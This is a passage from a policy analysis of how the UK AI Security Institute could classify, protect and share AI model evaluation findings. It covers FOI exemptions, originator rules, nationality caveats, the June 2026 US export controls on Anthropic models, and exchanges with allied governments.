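The exemption for confidential information covers only what the department obtained from someone else, so it would not normally cover AISI's own analysis of a model. AISI would need to rely on another exemption, and most of the others require a public interest test. Unfavourable findings about a model are therefore better protected if the developer reports them than if AISI discovers them.

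Officials should make every effort to consult the originator before releasing sensitive material, but the department decides and the developer has no veto. A requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner. Splitting the result also helps, because the department can release the scores without disclosing the bypass or having to defend withholding it. The department can sometimes refuse to confirm that it holds the information, which would be useful if someone asked for "any SECRET report on Larkspur".

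Developers should ask for a clause requiring AISI to notify them quickly of any request. AISI can promise to consult them, but can't promise to keep everything confidential, because a contract can't override the Act.

### Returning a SECRET finding to the developer

Suppose AISI marks the Larkspur bypass SECRET and needs to tell the two engineers who can fix it. They have no British clearance, and their company has no approved system for storing the document.

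The Ministry of Defence allows officials to show SECRET material to a prospective supplier's staff on government premises before awarding a contract, if each person has the appropriate checks or clearance. AISI could similarly sponsor the engineers for vetting and let them read the document in London.

This would work well for the developer's head of releases, who only needs to know what the bypass unlocks before deciding whether to delay the launch. It would suit the engineers much less. Vetting them could take longer than the repair, particularly for staff from abroad. The engineers would then have to return to the company, reproduce the bypass and write new filter rules on ordinary company computers. The rules and the examples used to test them would contain the secret that AISI was trying to keep off those computers.

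A finding from an international partner could be harder to share. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) allows vetting for British employees of companies that hold or have won a classified contract requiring access to international classified information. An American engineer whose company had only volunteered a model for testing would not qualify on that basis.

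AISI could instead lower the marking on the bypass. The Cabinet Office tells originators who reconsider a classification to balance protection against the need to use the information. The SECRET marking may protect little if the company's logs already contain the bypass. AISI could send the exact request to the two engineers as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE - RECIPIENTS ONLY under a non-disclosure agreement, and keep the SECRET marking on its analysis of which real networks are most exposed.

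The bypass would do just as much damage if it leaked from California, so it should have the same marking in both places. AISI would therefore have to lower the marking on its own copy too, accepting a greater risk of theft in exchange for a faster repair. This seems a good trade for a flaw that takes ten days to fix, but it may not be for one that nobody knows how to fix.

### Who is the originator?

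Only the originator may change a marking, so AISI and the developer need to know which of them it is. The Cabinet Office defines the originator as the person with authority over the creation or distribution of the information. That person is easy to identify for a memo written by one official, but harder to identify for a joint test. AISI writes the tasks and the report, but the developer's model generates most of the text in the transcripts, and the developer may also have supplied confidential details about its filters.

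This could soon cause a dispute. The developer might fix the bypass and want to describe it in Larkspur's system card, while AISI wants to keep it secret because the same request works on two other models. Or AISI might want to warn hospitals before the developer is ready to admit a flaw in its product. The GSCP has no procedure for resolving disagreements between two originators.

An agreement could avoid this by naming one originator for each part of the result:

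| Part | Originator | Consultation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, scores and method | AISI | The developer gets a few days to correct errors |
| Test items | AISI | None needed |
| Elicitation | Whoever devised the technique | The other party |
| Transcripts | AISI | The developer checks for confidential details |
| Description of the filters | The developer | AISI checks that it does not reveal the test |
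| Bypass | AISI | The developer, and any other company whose model has the same flaw |

Giving AISI control of information about the bypass would be the hardest term to negotiate, because it concerns the developer's own product. But AISI can find out whether the flaw affects rival models, and a developer that has repaired its own model has little reason to wait for rivals to repair theirs before disclosing the flaw. The agreement would need to still let the developer repair the flaw and report it where the law requires.

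Published agreements offer little guidance on shared rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Britain published memoranda of understanding with the same two companies in 2025, but these are statements of intent to cooperate rather than detailed security contracts, and they do not specify who could lower the marking on a transcript.

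The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about publication. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, and the evaluators keep control of publishing their findings. A similar clause in AISI's agreements would settle who may publish a report, but the parties would still have to agree on who marks the material behind it.

### The civil nuclear precedent

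Britain already requires one private industry to apply government classifications, even where no contract covers the work. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require civil nuclear companies to protect Sensitive Nuclear Information (SNI).

ONR's classification policy helps define a legal duty, though it would be only advice without the laws it describes. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 defines SNI as including information about activities at nuclear sites that, in the Secretary of State's view, needs protection for national security. The 2003 regulations add any information that requires a marking under the policy. In March 2014 the Secretary of State issued a notice under the Energy Act 2013 that also refers to the policy.

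ONR also gives a simpler working definition of SNI as information about activities at civil nuclear premises that would be valuable to someone planning an attack. ONR distinguishes the classification levels partly by how many defences the information would help an attacker defeat. Less detailed information that affects one layer of defence is typically OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, while highly detailed information that would help an attacker through several layers is typically SECRET.

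This test could work well for AI safeguards. A request that gets past one filter, while account checks and monitoring still work, would normally be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. A method that defeats all three would start at SECRET. Evaluators could count the safeguards defeated, which is a fairly concrete measure, and the marking would not depend on whether the likely victims were British. They would still need to consider what the model could do once the safeguards failed.

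But many entries in ONR's guide only name a type of document and leave the reader to judge whether a leak would be damaging or seriously damaging, which is the judgement an inexperienced engineer needs help with. ONR warns such staff not to rely on the guide alone, and expects each company to write its own version with examples from its work. An AI guide would also need examples from each company's work, and AISI would have to update it as models improved.

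The nuclear system has several advantages that frontier AI lacks. Parliament gave ministers the power to regulate the industry's security, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has inspectors. The 2001 Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to disclose information that might prejudice nuclear security if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. Vetting is also easier to arrange, and an ONR inspection guide lists companies that can sponsor applications. Much of the industry began in state ownership, so government markings were already familiar, and an operator can't move a reactor abroad to avoid the rules.

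AISI has technical expertise but no comparable statute or inspection powers. Most leading developers keep their main offices and models in the US. A British law would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but it would give the company a reason to do sensitive work elsewhere. Parliament could instead apply the duty to any company that sells frontier models in Britain, although enforcing it against staff in California would still be difficult.

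The Ministry of Defence allows departments to list classified items in a separate grading guide and refer to it in the Security Aspects Letter. AISI could publish a similar guide for evaluation results without waiting for a law, and ask each developer to accept it by contract. Companies could refuse, but those that accepted would all work from the same examples.

### The American route since June 2026

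The US government has moved part of the evaluation itself into its classified system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, and the order sets no threshold. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

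The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose them. The public may have to wait longer than these partners. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

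The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, all of which a developer would want an agreement to cover. But it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer would need a separate agreement or another law to get compensation for a leak. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

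Developers have less assurance about what they will receive in return. Agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model crossed the threshold without learning which tasks it solved. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to consider whether they will need staff with security clearances.

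US rules for protecting classified material may suit joint testing better than British defence contracts do. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires contractors to safeguard classified information released under cooperative research agreements, licences and grants as well as purchases. Joint research could bring a developer under these rules even if it sold the government nothing.

The American process also leaves less doubt about who the originator is. The government runs the classified benchmark and the NSA's director makes the designation, so the government is in a strong position to control both. But a developer may be unable to check a result that affects its release.

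Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how voluntary the framework is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but notes the substantial government machinery behind it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, pointing out that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

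The Center often criticizes the administration, but the timing supports its argument that companies may feel unable to refuse. Such pressure can get a government access to a model, but it is a poor way to agree on confidentiality, because a company afraid to refuse access is also badly placed to demand limits on how officials use the results.

### Confidentiality rules in Europe and California

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the information they obtain. The duty covers trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must have adequate cybersecurity. Developers therefore get legal protection for their evaluation results without having to negotiate it, but the duty falls mainly on the recipients and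 does not cover how developers mark their own files.

Developers that choose to sign the code of practice also commit to sending the AI Office a report on each model's risks, which they may redact only where national security laws that apply to them require it. They publish a summary as well where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, leaving out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

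These commitments could conflict with a British marking. If AISI gave a developer a SECRET finding, the developer might have to leave it out of its report to the AI Office to avoid an offence under British law. If the finding was OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and fell outside the Official Secrets Act, the marking would probably not count as a national security law. The developer would then have to choose between respecting AISI's marking and keeping its own commitment under the code. AISI could prevent this by agreeing in advance which findings the developer may report to other regulators.

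California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The GSCP does not require officials to print a reason beside a marking, so AISI could usefully borrow SB 53's requirement to give reasons.

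Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from using their models internally. The state exempts these from its public records law, whereas British officials would have to find an exemption for each request. The office may still share them with other authorities, including the federal government, after considering the risks. Breaking SB 53's publication and reporting rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

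SB 53 also limits what AISI could put in a contract. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who assess serious safety risks from warning California's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. If AISI asked a Californian developer to restrict knowledge of the Larkspur bypass to two named engineers, the agreement would need an exception for such warnings, even though AISI could not choose who received the warnings.

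## Restricting access by nationality

One of the two engineers who can repair the Larkspur bypass might be an Indian citizen who has lived in California for ten years. AISI could sponsor her vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement with her, but if it marked the bypass SECRET and added FIVE EYES ONLY, her citizenship would still exclude her.

A national caveat applies to foreigners living in Britain as well as those abroad. The UK government describes UK EYES ONLY as "not a matter of security clearance but one of nationality only", so a French researcher at AISI could not read a document marked this way, even with DV clearance and 20 years' residence in London. Material with this marking may leave the country only in exceptional circumstances, unless it is going to a British embassy, diplomatic mission or military unit.

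Only the originator can make an exception. If AISI wrote the report, it could agree to let the Indian engineer read it. But the policy sets no test for giving consent and no deadline for deciding, so AISI might have to decide her case while the flaw was still unfixed. Because caveats apply only at SECRET and above, this problem could arise only with the most sensitive parts of a result, which are also the parts she is most likely to need.

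### The case for a citizenship test

Some governments can compel their citizens to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, although lawyers disagree about how far that duty applies abroad. A government can also act without a law, by threatening a researcher's parents or detaining the researcher on a visit home. Vetting is a weak defence against such pressure because it mostly examines a person's past and present, so an honest researcher could pass every check and be threatened a year later.

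A leak to a foreign state is hard to punish or undo. The Official Secrets Act may not cover a foreign researcher who has left AISI and gone home, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Once another government has learned a jailbreak, that knowledge can't be taken back. Checking a passport is also much quicker than developed vetting (DV).

People who move between countries can take a lot of expertise with them. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe Yang Zhilin, who studied for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. They don't suggest that he took any secrets, but a researcher who had spent those years testing unreleased models would have found it hard not to take that knowledge with them.

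Departures like his were uncommon among the 100 leading AI researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang followed. All had taken their first degrees in China and were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

Citizenship is also a poor guide to a person's foreign connections. Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important AI papers, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). An American with close colleagues or investments in China would satisfy a FIVE EYES ONLY caveat, but a Danish engineer with neither would not.

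### Who a caveat would exclude

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that developers do not publish their employees' nationalities. The available figures measure birthplace, education or visa applications. They overstate the number of people a caveat would exclude, because many immigrants become citizens and some come from other Five Eyes countries.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the US had been born or educated abroad. China was the largest source, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the UK with 10 and Taiwan with nine. These figures are several years old.

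Sheehan and Zhuang used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Among authors at a leading AI conference in 2019 who worked at US institutions, 31% had earned that degree in the US, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe. At the same conference in 2022, researchers from China made up nearly half of all authors sampled, though more of them seemed to be staying in China.

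Newer figures suggest that developers will keep hiring from abroad. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that US citizens and permanent residents make up a small percentage of full-time graduate students in key technology fields at US universities. Non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare. Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic's certified applications for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, rose from 10 to 59 in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. These numbers are small and not all are for researchers, but both companies were recruiting abroad while Google, Amazon and Microsoft cut their applications.

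Even a caveat that admitted half of a developer's engineers would disrupt most teams. If the company formed teams without regard to nationality, 97% of five-person teams would include at least one excluded engineer. That engineer could not read the finding, join the meeting about it or check a colleague's fix.

AISI would have the same problem, because Irish and Commonwealth citizens are eligible for many civil service posts. AISI could lawfully hire an Indian or Nigerian specialist to design a test and then have to withhold the result from them.

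Frequent use of caveats could also discourage people from joining. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several prominent prosecutions of Chinese researchers had collapsed. Just Security warns that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would push talent towards competitors. A caveat on one document is much milder than a ban on foreign staff, but researchers might see little difference if every interesting result carried a caveat.

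### How much protection a caveat adds

AISI could restrict the bypass to a short list of named people without asking about nationality, so the benefit of a nationality caveat is the extra protection it adds to that list. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, and 300 of them hold none of the nationalities the caveat names. Each of the other 700 has a 0.1% chance of leaking the bypass. The table shows the chance of at least one leak if each of the 300 is three times as likely to leak it, and if each is 30 times as likely. The figures assume that people act independently and that a list of 20 has the same mix of nationalities as the company.

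| Who may read the bypass | Three times as likely | 30 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 staff | 80% | Over 99% |
| The 700 who pass the caveat | 50% | 50% |
| 20 named people | 3% | 18% |
| The 14 of those 20 who pass the caveat | 1.4% | 1.4% |

A short list reduces the risk much more than a caveat does in both cases. Adding the caveat to the list removes six people whom AISI had already decided it needed. That is a large loss for cutting the risk from 3% to 1.4%, but perhaps a reasonable one for cutting it from 18%.

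The numbers are invented, and the right multiple for AI researchers is very uncertain. It probably varies more between countries than a caveat can reflect, since FIVE EYES ONLY excludes Norwegians and Russians alike. It also depends on the document, because a foreign intelligence service might try hard to obtain a method for attacking power grids but not a jailbreak that its own hackers could find in a week.

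### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government applied a nationality rule to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 18 days. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. US officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

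An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the US or to any foreign person inside it. Violations would bring financial and civil penalties.

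The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, took effect immediately and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A script that Willison (2026) was using to message Fable 5 about once a minute lost access at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

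The rule depended on the US legal concept of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is new to treat a model itself as controlled technology, rather than its code or weights (the numbers it learns in training). The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

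One of the two legal grounds for the letter concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the rule covered all foreign nationals worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

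The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to use the model with more safeguards but not the one with fewer.

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls completely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that neither model needed a licence any longer, even for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described this as a return to the position before the government intervened, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore international partners' access to Mythos 5.

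| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to selected partners | Released to the public |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreigners; off for everyone | Licence required for all foreigners; off for everyone |
| 26 June | Named US organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's exempt | Still controlled |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available to US partners; some international partners still waiting | Available worldwide |

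Fox Business could not establish which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to important new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. None of its published commitments involved checking users' nationality.

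The letters restricted who could use the models, not who could read reports about them. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas AISI could check the passports of a report's 20 readers in an afternoon. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence that a nationality caveat on a report would be unworkable.

A developer that received a FIVE EYES ONLY report would need to know the nationality of everyone who could open the folder, search the email system or read the test logs. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. A company that waited until its first restricted report to collect this information would have to do so in a hurry.

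For evaluators, access to the model is also hard to separate from access to the result. Just Security notes that a biological or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it, and evaluators need to use the model to write the report. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the 12 June letter Anthropic would have had to obtain a licence before AISI's staff in London could repeat the work.

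### NOFORN and AUKUS

American agencies have long used a stricter marking, NOFORN, which means "not releasable to foreign nationals". It bars access by anyone who is not a US citizen, including officials from the closest allies, unless the originating agency agrees. A British caveat can name partners, as UK/US EYES ONLY does, but an American official who wants to include an ally has to replace NOFORN with a marking that lists the countries allowed.

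Restricting access by nationality has caused trouble even when allies were fighting together. During the Iraq war, British and Australian officers worked inside American headquarters, but the US military kept many plans and reports on a secret network that foreigners could not freely use. Pentagon rules now limit NOFORN to intelligence, naval nuclear propulsion and a few other exceptions. Staff are not supposed to add the marking to an ordinary military plan just to be safe.

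Australia, the UK and the US announced the AUKUS defence partnership in September 2021. Its largest project is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which required sharing American information about naval reactors, one of those protected subjects. This information is normally NOFORN. Although Australia had been an intelligence partner of the US for decades, it could not receive the information until the three governments had signed a special agreement, which came into force in February 2022.

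In September 2024 the US also stopped requiring export licences for much of its defence trade with Australia and the UK, provided the organisations involved enrol as authorised users. But the exemption does not change a document's marking, so a British engineer at an enrolled company still could not read a NOFORN report without the originator's agreement.

Most of this evidence is about delay and inconvenience. It doesn't show how many leaks NOFORN has prevented, and there would be little public evidence of that even if the marking worked well. But submarine projects last for decades and can tolerate months of negotiation over access, whereas a jailbreak may need to be fixed within days. Before AISI tests a model, it should therefore decide which partners will be allowed to see the results under a caveat.

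### Dual nationals

The UK policy does not mention dual nationals. A British-Iranian researcher is a British national, so on a plain reading she could open a document marked UK EYES ONLY. But Iran treats its dual nationals as Iranians only, and has imprisoned several. The rule may therefore give access to someone at serious risk of pressure from a foreign state while denying it to a Danish researcher who faces almost none.

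Excluding every dual national would be worse, because it would treat a British citizen with an Irish passport as a security risk and encourage staff to hide a second nationality that their employer should know about.

American export law has two rules for foreigners who have held more than one citizenship. The Commerce Department's regulations use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department's arms regulations use every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who was born in China and became Canadian counts as Canadian under the Commerce rule, but as both Chinese and Canadian under the State rule.

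Both sets of regulations normally treat US permanent residents as Americans. If the Indian engineer in California has a green card, US export law doesn't restrict her access because of her nationality, but a FIVE EYES ONLY marking still does.

AISI would need to choose a rule and explain it in the document, because a company in San Francisco would probably apply the American rule by habit. The simplest rule would be to accept anyone with at least one listed nationality and leave concerns about a particular second nationality to vetting.

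### Limits set by discrimination law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so an employer who keeps someone off a project because of their citizenship may be discriminating unlawfully. The Act allows proportionate action to safeguard national security, and it exempts some nationality rules that legislation or ministers impose. AISI would have a fairly good argument for putting a nationality caveat on a report built from secret intelligence, but a weaker one for a report on a jailbreak that the developer will repair in ten days, particularly if limiting access to a list of named people would protect the report almost as well.

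An American developer has less protection if it follows a British caveat. US law generally prohibits employers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. It makes an exception when an American law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires such discrimination, but an AISI marking is none of these. A developer that hired only Five Eyes citizens for its safeguards team, so that everyone could read AISI's reports, could therefore break the law. Selecting people by birthplace or ancestry would risk breaking a separate ban on discrimination by national origin.

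Companies trying to comply with American export rules have made expensive mistakes. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The company had required permanent residents to produce foreign passports, which it did not ask of US citizens.

AISI could reduce the risk by asking the developer to name engineers and deciding itself whether each may read the report. The developer would not then have to sort its staff by nationality, although it would still need legal advice if AISI rejected someone.

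### Alternatives to a citizenship test

The second Commerce Department letter of June 2026 released Mythos 5 to listed institutions and exempted their foreign employees, so each institution could use its normal staff. The UK marking [ORGANISATION] USE ONLY similarly limits access by organisation, and it also allows access for staff who don't need the result.

Releasing information to named people after vetting takes more work. Just Security recommends matching the checks to the harm each person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and government watch lists. People who run biological or cyber evaluations, or use unreleased models, would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the most rigorous checks, which would continue after they started work.

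The US arms regulations already provide a model for the middle group. Under section 126.18, nationality alone does not prohibit access to technical data. A company may instead rely on a clearance from the host government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Such checks would be more useful to AISI than a passport check, because they could flag a British citizen with a hidden business in a hostile country and clear a Dane with no connection to one.

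Screening for contacts also has problems. Someone who calls her mother in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with a Chinese national, so a careless reviewer could end up screening by nationality or ancestry again. California law requires employers to tell candidates what certain outside background investigations will cover and to let them request a copy of the report. One specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests the government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

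A new arrival in Britain may also have trouble getting SC clearance, because departments often want to check several years of UK residence. Vetting could therefore exclude some of the people a nationality caveat would, but each case would be decided individually, and those excluded could become eligible later.

A third method is to release information according to where the reader works. Australia has a caveat that restricts information to its own government, but some agencies can share this material with Five Eyes representatives on exchange or long postings there. The Australian Government's *Policy amendment* extended this permission to all members of Australia's intelligence community and Department of Defence. A British official working in one of these agencies can therefore read documents that are withheld from British officials in London.

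AISI could apply the same idea to engineers who visit London to read the bypass. The document would be secure in the building, but the engineers could still disclose what they remembered.

| Restriction | Who gets access | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Nationals of listed countries | Quick to check for a short list | Excludes trusted specialists and ignores other foreign ties |
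| Named organisation | Staff of listed bodies | Teams can keep working together | Admits people with no need for the result |
| Named person after vetting | Individuals who pass checks matched to their role | Considers each person's conduct and contacts | Slow unless the checks are done in advance |
| Place of work | People inside an approved office | The host can supervise access | Impractical for a repair team elsewhere |

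These methods work better together. For the Larkspur bypass, AISI and the developer could agree on two engineers and two deputies before the test, and screen all four for foreign contacts. AISI could then name them individually, whatever their citizenship. The developer would also log what people asked the model and what it produced. According to Just Security, this is more useful for AI than the usual record of who opened which file, because a model can generate sensitive information on demand.

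Some nationality limits would remain for work on weapons. US arms regulations set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, and a company can't always predict whether a model's answer will count as controlled technical data. Just Security therefore expects developers to keep some employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons information. Those employees could still use the model for other work, so this restriction would be much narrower than the one of 12 June.

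AISI should save the caveat for cases that these methods can't handle. For example, another Five Eyes country might share intelligence for building a test only on condition that no other countries' nationals see it. AISI could put that intelligence in a separate annex marked with the caveat and leave the caveat off the main report, so that the Indian engineer could still read the part she needed to repair the model.

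## Sending results to allied governments

Suppose Japan's AI institute asks AISI for its results on Larkspur, the invented model, because Japanese power companies are thinking of buying it. AISI has not marked the main report FIVE EYES ONLY, so nationality doesn't prevent sharing. But the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) sets five conditions for giving classified information to a foreign government. AISI's work must require the exchange, the recipient must need to know the information, the originator must already have agreed to the exchange, the partner must be able and willing to protect the information, and both sides must agree on how to protect it.

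AISI can agree to share its own scores and methods. It would have to ask the developer before sharing anything the developer originated, such as a description of Larkspur's filters.

### The agreement, the marking and the channel

AISI should start by checking whether the UK has a general security agreement with Japan, which is a treaty in which each government agrees to protect the other's classified information about as well as its own. In March 2020 the UK had eight such agreements, with Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain. It signed a similar one with the EU that December.

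The 2020 list is an incomplete guide to who may receive British secrets. It omits Australia, Canada and the US, which are among Britain's closest intelligence partners, and the Ministry of Defence makes separate arrangements for defence information. It also omits Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, so AISI would have to ask the Cabinet Office whether a newer or narrower agreement covers them.

Japan is on the list, so AISI could in principle send it a SECRET document. AISI would still need to confirm that the treaty covers the Japanese institute, which belongs to a public agency rather than a ministry.

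AISI would then add the UK prefix, which is compulsory on anything sent abroad at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. It could also print release conditions underneath. For the Larkspur report, these might be "For the institute's evaluation team only. Use only to test safeguards. Ask AISI before sharing further."

A document's classification determines how officials may send it. They should normally encrypt OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE documents, but may send them unencrypted if no suitable method exists, local policy allows it and the originator accepts the risk. AISI should not use this exception for elicitation techniques, because they could help an attacker. Officials may not send SECRET documents over an ordinary network without approved encryption. The UK government suggests setting up a secure link, or agreeing on an encryption product, with partners who exchange information often. AISI would have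 to do this well before it had anything urgent to send.

### Finding an equivalent level

Most countries have a classification level similar to SECRET. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is harder to match because many governments, and NATO, use a level called RESTRICTED, which the UK abolished in 2014. British officials treat a partner's RESTRICTED document as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but protect it more strictly than the UK's own documents at that level. They may send it over the open internet only with approved encryption, and they generally cannot use the exception that allows unencrypted email.

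Information can also change level when it crosses a border. Foreign governments treat plain OFFICIAL documents as unclassified, although they should still get British consent before publishing them. The UK has no CONFIDENTIAL level, so it generally handles a partner's CONFIDENTIAL documents as SECRET. A Canadian finding marked CONFIDENTIAL would therefore go onto AISI's isolated network. The UK government reminds officials not to demand SECRET clearance from foreign partners who want to read their own CONFIDENTIAL material.

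The US has no RESTRICTED level either. Below its lowest classification, Confidential, it has controlled unclassified information (CUI). American agencies may use this label only when a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits them to protect the information, whereas OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE depends on the likely damage from a leak. The Larkspur bypass might fit the CUI category for weaknesses in information systems. An elicitation technique fits less obviously, so CAISI might struggle to label a document that AISI had marked easily.

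British officials protect a partner's unclassified information as plain OFFICIAL, and this includes American Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Unless the two institutes had agreed on something stricter, an official who applied this rule literally could give a sensitive American report no more protection than an ordinary memo. American agencies can also limit CUI to named countries, but the UK does not allow such limits on information below SECRET.

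An Australian official could also easily mistake the British marking for Australia's similarly named OFFICIAL: Sensitive. The Australian marking is for information whose loss would cause limited damage, while the British one is for information whose loss would cause moderate damage.

AISI could avoid most of these problems by stating in the covering letter who may read the report, how to store it and whether to encrypt it. A Japanese or American evaluator could follow those instructions without knowing what OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE means.

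### Consent to share it further

A government that receives a classified result may use it only for the agreed purpose and needs the originator's consent to pass it on. Britain accepts the same duties for what it receives. Even a partner's unclassified information should not go to a third country or the public without permission.

This becomes awkward when a report has several contributors. Suppose CAISI supplied the scaffold that raised Larkspur's score from 19 to 31, and an American intelligence agency helped design one of the simulated networks. AISI would need both to agree before it sent the full report to Japan, and the guide sets no deadline for a reply. If either refused or was slow to answer, Japan would get nothing, not even the parts that AISI wrote alone.

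AISI could put each contributor's material in its own annex so that it can still send the rest. It could also list the institutes that may eventually see the material and ask for consent when it receives it. CAISI is more likely to answer if AISI asks as a matter of routine before the test than if it asks urgently afterwards.

A non-British researcher at AISI usually needs the partner's written approval to read its CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET documents. The rules are clearer than the GSCP about dual nationals. Someone with British and another nationality may read this material without prior approval if there is no actual or potential conflict of loyalty. At TOP SECRET, access is likely to be limited to people whose only nationality is that of a country in the agreement. RESTRICTED has no compulsory nationality rule.

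### Whom a Five Eyes marking reaches

AISI works with allied evaluators mainly through the Network, which has ten members. Only four of them belong to the Five Eyes.

| Membership | Members | May their nationals read a FIVE EYES ONLY result? |
|---|---|---|
| The Network and the Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, the UK, the US | Yes |
| The Network only | The EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | No |
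| The Five Eyes only | New Zealand | Yes |

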